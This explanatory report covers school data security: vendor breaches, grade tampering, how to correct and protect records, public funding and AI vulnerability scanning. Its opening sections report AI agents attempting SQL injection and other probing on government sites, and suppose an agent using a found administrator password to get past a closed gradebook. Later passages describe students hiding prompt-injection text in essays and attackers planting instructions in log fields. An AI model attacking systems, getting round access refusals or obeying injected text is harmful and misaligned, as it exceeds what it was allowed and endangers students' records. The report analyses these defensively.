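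The task seems to have been harmless, because the requests match a question that doesn't call for hacking. The question comes from DeepSearchQA, a set of web research problems published by Google, and is about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors in 2017-18 relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

At one point an agent nevertheless tried SQL injection, an old attack in which someone puts part of a database command where a website expects a simple value. (Prompt injection, despite the similar name, targets AI models rather than databases.) The agent replaced the number that stands for a state with a condition that is always true, which can make the database behind a badly built site return everything it has. In the preceding 40 seconds, the site had received requests with other odd values, such as zero, a negative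 number and two states at once.

Cable and colleagues say the purpose of those requests is unclear without seeing the agents' reasoning. A fairly innocent explanation is that an agent was trying to get data on several states in one reply and kept changing its request. The attempt failed, and the site's data was public. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), a department spokesperson said the department's reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases".

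### Whose agents were they?

Transluce's evidence points to OpenAI but does not prove that the agents came from there. More than 10,000 of the requests had a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 percent of those fit the DeepSearchQA question. However, anyone can add a tag or download the question. ABC News reported Transluce's view that the agents appeared to originate from OpenAI.

Transluce was more cautious about a similar incident, in which agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 tried basic attacks on Library and Archives Canada. It wrote that it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the methods resembled earlier activity it had attributed to the company. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, applies this caveat to both incidents, but Transluce's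 own report applies it only to the Canadian one.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and with Census Bureau data. The information was public. OpenAI said it had found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to accounts and no changes to the commission's data. It said it was reviewing Transluce's findings, but by early October it had not publicly confirmed that the agents on the Education Department's site were its own.

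For a school, what these agents did when a simple request failed matters more than whose they were. The site held only public statistics and the agents had no account there, but an agent inside an SIS would start with access to children's records. Bot Mutiny also lists attempts by agents on other government sites to guess file names, sign up with disposable email addresses and reuse exposed access keys. Suppose a school clerk asks an agent to fill in a missing mark from last term, and the SIS refuses because the term is closed. A well-behaved agent would tell the clerk. One that behaved like those on the government sites might look for another way in, such as using an administrator's password it found in a shared document.

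This is a guess about how such an agent would behave in a school, based on incidents elsewhere. The agents that Transluce found were apparently answering test questions on the open web, and a vendor's agent may have far fewer tools. But the danger would remain even if schools and vendors kept out every criminal with attack software such as ARTEX.

### Students changed grades long before AI

Most of the breaches at school vendors were thefts, which left the original records unchanged. Altering records does a different kind of harm, because a changed grade can lose a student a scholarship or give one to somebody else. But a school that finds the change can usually undo it, unlike a theft.

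Students have been changing grades with simple methods for years. In 2018, police in Concord, California, arrested a 16-year-old who had allegedly sent teachers a link to a fake copy of their login page. One teacher fell for it, and the student then changed the grades of 10 to 15 students, raising some and lowering others. At the University of Iowa, a student used a device that records keystrokes to steal staff members' logins. Prosecutors said he changed grades more than 90 times over 21 months, until an instructor noticed.

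The best figures on students as attackers come from Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined 215 reports of insider breaches in the education sector. Students caused more than half of them, according to the ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Warns of Student-Led Data Breaches in UK Schools* gives the exact share as 57 percent and the period as January 2022 to August 2024. Stolen logins accounted for 30 percent of the incidents, and students caused 97 percent of those.

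That is about 63 incidents in which a student used someone else's login, often after guessing a weak password or finding one on a piece of paper. The 57 percent is a share of the insider incidents that schools reported. It excludes outside criminals and students who weren't caught, so it doesn't mean that students cause most breaches of school data.

Some of these students changed records as well as reading them. SC Media's *ICO warns of student-led data breaches in UK schools* describes one student who used a staff login to manipulate data belonging to more than 9,000 people. It is unclear from the reports whether the data included grades. The National Crime Agency says students may hack for a dare, notoriety, revenge or money, according to Schools Week's *Pupils behind more than half of insider school cyber attacks*.

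### Do agents let more students do it?

If students have to log in as a teacher to change grades, agents probably don't enable many more of them to do it. Computer Weekly reports that only 5 percent of the 215 British incidents, or about 11, involved sophisticated techniques. Most of the others needed only an opportunity, such as an unattended laptop or a password on a sticky note. An agent could write a better fake login page than the 16-year-old in Concord did, but the student's own page was good enough to fool a teacher.

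Prompt injection changes this more, because the student doesn't have to steal a password or fake a login page. Anyone who can hand in an essay can add a line to it. A student who would never break into a teacher's account might see this as a joke or a fair response to being marked by a machine. Text that works can also spread through a school in a day. Li and colleagues showed that one piece of text can work across many questions, so students can copy it without understanding it.

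A student who cheats with a hidden line of text leaves evidence in a file submitted under their own name. By contrast, someone who uses a teacher's password leaves a log entry in the teacher's name, and the school has to work out who logged in. If the school keeps the original files, it can search them all for hidden text once it finds the first case. If the LMS keeps only the text the agent extracted, the line will still be there, but not the white lettering that shows the student meant to hide it.

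The effect of an injection also depends on how much teachers let agents do. If a teacher reads every essay and uses the agent only for a second opinion, a student gains little from an injection. If a district lets an agent mark thousands of short answers that no person reads, any student can try to cheat with very little chance of being noticed.

### How a school can put a grade right

A school can correct a grade more easily if the right one was recorded earlier. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 62 and an agent later changes the mark to 92. The gradebook history should show both marks and the time of the change, so the teacher can restore the 62. But if the agent marked the essay itself and gave it 92 because of a hidden line, the logs and backups contain no earlier mark to restore, and somebody has to mark the essay again.

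The first difficulty with a changed grade is noticing it. Students rarely complain about a mark that is too high. A teacher with 120 students may not remember each one's marks, and the grade history records the agent's changes as the teacher's. A weekly list of changes to marks more than about two weeks old would be short enough to read and would contain most of the suspicious changes. A burst of changes at three in the morning is also a clue, unless the teacher has set the agent to work overnight.

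Logs are useful only while the district or vendor keeps them. With access logs as short as those that survived at PowerSchool, a school that became suspicious in June could not check who had opened the gradebook in October. It would need at least a full school year of access logs, even if the gradebook's own history went back further.

If a school restores its whole database from a backup to undo tampering, it loses every genuine mark and attendance record entered since the backup was made. It is usually better to load the backup separately, list the grades that differ from the current ones and ask teachers to explain the differences. This works only if the backup is older than the tampering and neither the agent nor the person behind it could change the backup too.

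Schools can also check grades against copies kept outside the LMS. Many schools use the LMS for day-to-day marks and send final grades to the SIS, which produces the transcript, the official list of those grades. If someone changes a mark in the LMS after that transfer, the two records will differ, and comparing them will reveal the change. If the change came before the transfer, both systems hold the same wrong grade, but the school can still check it against report cards already sent home, the teacher's own notes or the marked work.

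The harm from a wrong transcript is harder to undo after the school sends it. The school can issue a new one within minutes, but a university may already have made its decision, and a student who lost a place because somebody lowered a grade may have missed the deadline to apply elsewhere. It makes sense to compare grades with older copies just before transcripts go out, while the school can still fix mistakes without having to explain them to anyone else.

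## Measures that limit what a breach can take

A school can't undo the theft of a record the way it can correct a changed grade, so a vendor's best hope is to stop thieves before they copy much or to hold less data worth copying. The table compares six ways to do this for a company like the one behind Josie Pruitt's reading app, with five employees and perhaps 300 districts as customers. The costs are rough estimates.

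| Measure | Step it interrupts | Cost to a five-person vendor | Evidence from school vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA that resists phishing | Logging in with a stolen password | Under $500 for security keys | Fairly strong: PowerSchool's support portal needed only a password |
| Prompt removal of old accounts | Logging in with a forgotten credential | An hour or two a month | Strong: Illuminate |
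| Support access that expires | Getting from the vendor's tools to a district's records | A few days of programming, and slower support | Strong: PowerSchool customers with remote support off kept their data |
| Separate storage and keys for each district | Reaching many districts with one login | Weeks of programming, more for an old product | Weak: PowerSchool already had separate databases |
| Limits and alarms on bulk export | Copying on a large scale | A few days of programming, and someone to answer at night | Moderate: nobody stopped the copying at PowerSchool or ETS |
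| Deletion | None, but it leaves less to copy | A few days of programming, and agreement with each district | Strong: three large breaches included very old records |

### Stolen passwords and forgotten keys

A code sent by text message gives limited protection, because a fake login page can ask for the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA uses a physical security key, or a passkey stored on a phone or laptop. The device ties each login to the address of the site that asked for it, so a response given to a fake page will not work on the real one. In a 2019 study, Google found that text-message codes stopped 76 percent of targeted attacks, while security keys stopped all of them.

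This may help explain why, in the survey that Merod reported, phishing and email takeovers remained common although most districts used MFA.

Even the stronger kind of MFA doesn't cover credentials made for programs, so an access key like the one used to get into Illuminate's account normally works without a second check. The big cloud companies let a vendor list its keys and see when each was last used. A vendor can also switch its programs to temporary credentials that expire within hours, so a thief who finds one three years later can't use it. Giving each employee a single company login makes departures simpler, because disabling it blocks that person from signing in to any product that depends on it. But disabling the login doesn't cancel keys and tokens the person created, which need a separate check.

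### One engineer, one district, one afternoon

The US standards agency NIST tells organisations to assume that attackers will get hold of the devices staff use for remote access, and to restrict what those devices can reach to the minimum, according to a summary of its guidance by Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner. For a school vendor, this could mean that an engineer requests access to one district's data for a stated reason, and the access ends after a few hours. A stolen login would then give access to very little most of the time. In a company of five, the engineer and the approver may be the same person, which makes approval a weak check, but the access would still expire.

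Keeping each district's data in a separate database protects districts only if the logins are separate too. Each PowerSchool district had its own database, but a single support login could open them all, so the attacker went through them one after another.

Encrypting each district's records with a different key can help limit a breach, because an engineer fixing a problem in one district then needs only that district's key. Cloud companies typically charge about $1 a month for each key they manage, so keys for 300 districts would cost about $3,600 a year, and there are cheaper designs. Rebuilding an existing product to use separate keys would cost far more. If one administrator can use every key, anyone who takes over that administrator's account could still read every district's records. Separate keys might therefore have achieved nothing at Illuminate, where the stolen key had administrator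 rights. No public account of a breach at a school vendor seems to show how well separate keys limit the damage.

Limits on bulk export are cheaper, and they could have greatly reduced the number of customers affected by the PowerSchool breach. If the attacker reached the roughly 6,500 customers that The Record reported, the script opened a new database about every two minutes for eight and a half days. With a limit of ten databases per login in any 24 hours, the same attack would have reached about 90 customers, or 1.4 percent. An attacker who knew about the limit could have stayed longer or stolen a second login, but staying longer would have given the vendor more time to notice.

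Unlike a limit, an alarm works only if someone responds to it, and Illuminate's alerts went unread. A small vendor could send one kind of alert, such as "one account has exported more than 1,000 student records", to the phone of someone who can cut off access. It could also add an invented student to each district's records. No teacher has a reason to open that record, so a program that reads it is probably copying everything.

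### How much deletion saves

Suppose a district has 10,000 students spread evenly over 13 grades, so that about 770 leave each year. If its vendor keeps the records of everyone who left in the past 20 years, a thief who copies the database gets:

10,000 + (20 × 770) = 25,400 records

Deleting the 15,400 records of students who have left would cut the total by about 61 percent. In general, with *N* current students, *L* students leaving each year and *Y* years of old records, deletion removes a fraction *LY* / (*N* + *LY*) of the total.

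| Years that the vendor keeps leavers' records | Leavers' records | Total exposed | Reduction compared with 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 61% |
| 1 | 770 | 10,770 | 58% |
| 5 | 3,850 | 13,850 | 45% |
| 7 | 5,390 | 15,390 | 39% |
| 20 | 15,400 | 25,400 | – |

A vendor can therefore keep leavers' records for a year, in case a student returns or a parent disputes a mark, and still get nearly all of the benefit. Districts with older records could remove a larger share. Peel's went back to 1965, and a district of constant size with 60 years of leavers could remove 82 percent of its records. The example also leaves out children who move away before finishing school, as Josie might, so a real district probably has more leavers than this.

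EPIC, the privacy group that persuaded the FTC to strengthen its deletion order against Illuminate, calls data minimisation the best way to prevent and reduce security risks. The case that it reduces them is stronger than the case that it prevents them. Deletion limits what a thief can take however they got in, even through a flaw nobody knew about, and no other measure in the first table can do that. But it doesn't make a break-in much less likely, and it doesn't protect the 10,000 current students unless the vendor also drops fields it doesn't need.

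Counting records also gives each one equal weight, although some fields can do far more harm than others. If a district can't delete a former student's whole record, removing the health notes, custody notes and government ID numbers would still prevent much of the harm from a breach.

Deletion has to cover backups too, since the Illuminate attacker copied backups. The usual solution is to let each backup expire after a fixed time, such as 90 days. Deletion helps less when an attacker has access for a long time. If ETS had deleted each file a week after loading it, the attacker would have found few old files in May, but could have copied every new one until September.

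### Transcripts and other records that schools must keep

A district can't delete everything, because former students need proof of their education for decades. Massachusetts splits the record in two. Its schools must keep the transcript, with the student's name, courses and grades, for at least 60 years after the student leaves. They must destroy the rest, which can include test results, evaluations and discipline notes, within seven years. Alberta's seven-year rule for student records would also prevent a school board there from deleting everything after one year.

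None of these rules requires old records to stay in the live SIS. A district could export each former student's transcript to an archive that has its own logins, no remote support and no connection to other products. The archive needs each student's name, birth date and years of attendance to identify the right person, but not a current address or medical alerts. Few people will request transcripts each day, so the archive can release files one at a time and block bulk export.

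In the example, a thief who broke into the SIS would then get 10,000 full records, and one who broke into the archive would get 15,400 thin ones. The thin records still include names and birth dates, so the archive must be secure too. It could also become one more forgotten system, particularly if the district pays another vendor to run it. A district with few requests could keep the archive on two encrypted offline drives in different buildings, but someone would have to check every year or so that the drives still work. The archive would also give the school an independent copy of old grades if anyone tampered with the live ones.

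### Would fewer, larger vendors be safer?

A large vendor can afford a security team that works through the night, while a small company that makes a reading app may not have one full-time security specialist. Districts that relied on a few large vendors would also have fewer companies to vet. But a break-in at a large vendor can expose far more children's data at once.

Suppose 100 vendors each hold the records of 100,000 students, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing them all in a given year. On average, thieves take 100,000 records a year. The average is the same if one company holds all 10 million records and has the same 1 percent chance, but breaches are rarer and larger. At least one of the 100 vendors has a breach in about 63 percent of years, while the single company may go decades without one and then lose all 10 million records at once.

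Consolidation therefore reduces the average loss only if the large vendor is less likely to be breached than small ones. Its security staff should help, but criminals also have reason to put much more effort into stealing 10 million records. Recent breaches don't show whether large vendors are safer. PowerSchool, Instructure and ETS were all large organisations with security staff or monitoring, but only a large vendor can have a breach of that size, and breaches at small vendors rarely make the news. Nobody seems to have published the comparison needed, which is the share of records lost at small and large vendors.

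It is also unclear whether one huge loss is worse than many small ones with the same total. A child whose diagnosis leaks is harmed about as much however many others are in the same file. A fraudster can use only so many identities, so each victim of a huge breach may be less likely to suffer fraud. But a company that holds everyone's data is under more pressure to pay a ransom, and taking its product offline affects every customer, as universities found when Canvas went down during exams. Districts would also find it even harder to negotiate with a company that had no real competitors.

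Schools can get some of the benefit without a more concentrated market. If a school replaces four reading apps with one, three companies no longer need records about its students, which seems clearly worthwhile. Mergers between vendors are harder to defend unless the combined company also limits how many districts' data one login can reach. A merger may not reduce the number of systems, because the buyer often keeps the old product running on its old servers.

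### Public help in late 2026

American schools have lost much of the free security help they used to get. The biggest change came in 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security stopped funding MS-ISAC, the threat-sharing centre for state and local public bodies. Federal money had paid for free membership for more than 20 years. The centre had 18,574 members on the day the funding ended and 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). The 2026 figure covers cities, hospitals and police departments as well as schools. MS-ISAC's count of school members alone for 2025-26 is higher, at 6,116, probably because it includes districts that had not started paying and that the centre had only just begun to remove.

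The lowest fee is $1,495 a year, for members with budgets under $25 million, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some very small members get a discount or pay nothing. However, a small district may have nobody with the time to use the service.

State governments have filled part of the gap. Fifteen were paying for membership for all their local bodies by June. Texas bought a membership open to more than 6,000 public bodies through November 2026, according to GovTech, and Kansas bought one that included its school districts through September, according to Fletcher's *Public schools eligible for statewide MS-ISAC membership*. Schools in both states therefore depend on renewals. The 15 states had added only 2,895 organisations, which suggests many eligible bodies never signed up.

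A budget deficit led Washington to end its membership, which cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it concluded that membership wasn't worth the money.

The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still offers free tools and advice, but it has also shrunk. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut about $707 million more and end funding for federal school safety programmes, according to Signal Media's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*. Clark and Mannix reported that the proposal could mean 900 more layoffs (*This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, 2026).

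Two Senate proposals would instead add federal funding. Senator Mark Warner's bill would restore MS-ISAC's federal funding (GovTech, *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC*, 2026). He and Senator Marsha Blackburn also proposed $20 million over two years for school cybersecurity (SC Media, *Senate bill proposes new cybersecurity resources for K-12 schools*, 2026). Neither appears to have become law. The $20 million is about $1,500 for each of the roughly 13,000 US districts, or one year of MS-ISAC's lowest fee. The most useful part may be the proposed registry of incidents, which could help researchers estimate how often schools and their vendors are breached.

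The largest dedicated fund is a three-year cybersecurity pilot run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), worth up to $200 million. Schools and libraries submitted 2,734 applications requesting $3.7 billion, more than 18 times the budget, according to THE Journal's *FCC Reports Strong Interest in Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2024). By 1 September 2026, the FCC had committed only $129.5 million to 570 applicants and paid out $38.6 million, and 337 of those applicants had not submitted any invoices, according to Funds For Learning (2026), a company that advises schools on such programmes.

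Slow payment doesn't mean the pilot has failed, because applicants usually have to receive the equipment or service before they can claim. But money has gone fastest to firewalls and slowest to monitoring. A district's firewall can't protect records on a vendor's servers, and many of the worst thefts from vendors lasted days or months because nobody was watching. A permanent programme may not follow. The pilot's forms and processes come from E-Rate, which subsidises schools' internet connections, and Langreo (2026) reported in *‘Essential Infrastructure’* that the FCC might limit or end E-Rate.

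Most of this help goes to districts. It can stop a criminal from taking over a teacher's email account, but it wouldn't have secured PowerSchool's support portal or disabled Illuminate's old key. States could also use their buying power on vendors. A state that can buy one security membership for thousands of public bodies could presumably also hire a few people to examine the 20 vendors that hold its most sensitive student data, and refuse to approve any that let one support login open every district's records.

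### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Vendors can use AI to look for flaws in their own software before criminals do. The biggest public test of this is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects search their code with its Mythos model. Most school products contain a lot of open-source software, which is code that anyone can read and reuse.

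The security firm VulnCheck called Glasswing's results a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger grew by 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

Setting 217 against 37,966 makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of those findings are unchecked candidates that Anthropic hasn't reported to anyone. Anthropic (2026) gives a fuller count for the same date:

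| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of what they had been told about. It isn't clear why Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes and its ledger 217, though the ledger may lag behind. Cornelißen (2026) also pointed out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. But VulnCheck is right about the main point, which is that the queue for people to check what the AI found and the queue for people to repair it are both growing.

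Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck tracked 34 reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed a higher share, 94.2 percent of what they checked, partly because their figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may not consider worth fixing. Curl is also only one project, and experts have examined its code for years, so a school app might well have more serious flaws.

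Companies with many engineers have gained the most so far. Techzine reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic said that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. If a scan of Josie's reading app produced 60 reports, and each took half a day to check and repair, the company's only engineer would need six weeks.

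AI can write the repairs too, but they may be faulty. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the patches both closed every route an attacker could use and avoided breaking something else. Some passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place, which is especially dangerous for a company with nobody who can tell. However, both models are now a generation or more old, and many flaws in a small web app are simpler than these six. For example, if a page doesn't check whether a teacher belongs to the right district, the repair may need only one extra line.

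Small vendors can also protect their users faster than the open-source projects can. The reading app runs in one place, so a repair protects every district as soon as the company installs it, while a repair to an open-source library protects users only after they install it. A company that has never been able to afford a penetration test could learn a lot from even a short AI scan. Small firms may still gain least, because the scan is now cheap but they still have to pay an engineer to fix what it finds.

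Free vulnerability scanning won't directly reach most small vendors. The service described in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) is for open-source projects, and most school products are closed-source. Vendors benefit when someone fixes an open-source library they use, but only after they install the new version. Turning on automatic updates for those libraries is probably the cheapest way for a small vendor to benefit from AI-assisted defence, although an update occasionally breaks something.

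Finding flaws in code also doesn't stop attackers from using stolen logins, which is how they got into PowerSchool, Illuminate and ETS. AI may help more with stolen logins by reading logs and alerts when nobody at a small company is awake. The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic says Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account, but that is one case, reported by the company that sells the model. An attacker can also put text into a log, for example by typing instructions to the AI in the username box, so a vendor shouldn't give such a system access to student records. It could safely let the AI suspend a suspicious login until morning, since a mistake would only lock one employee out for the night.
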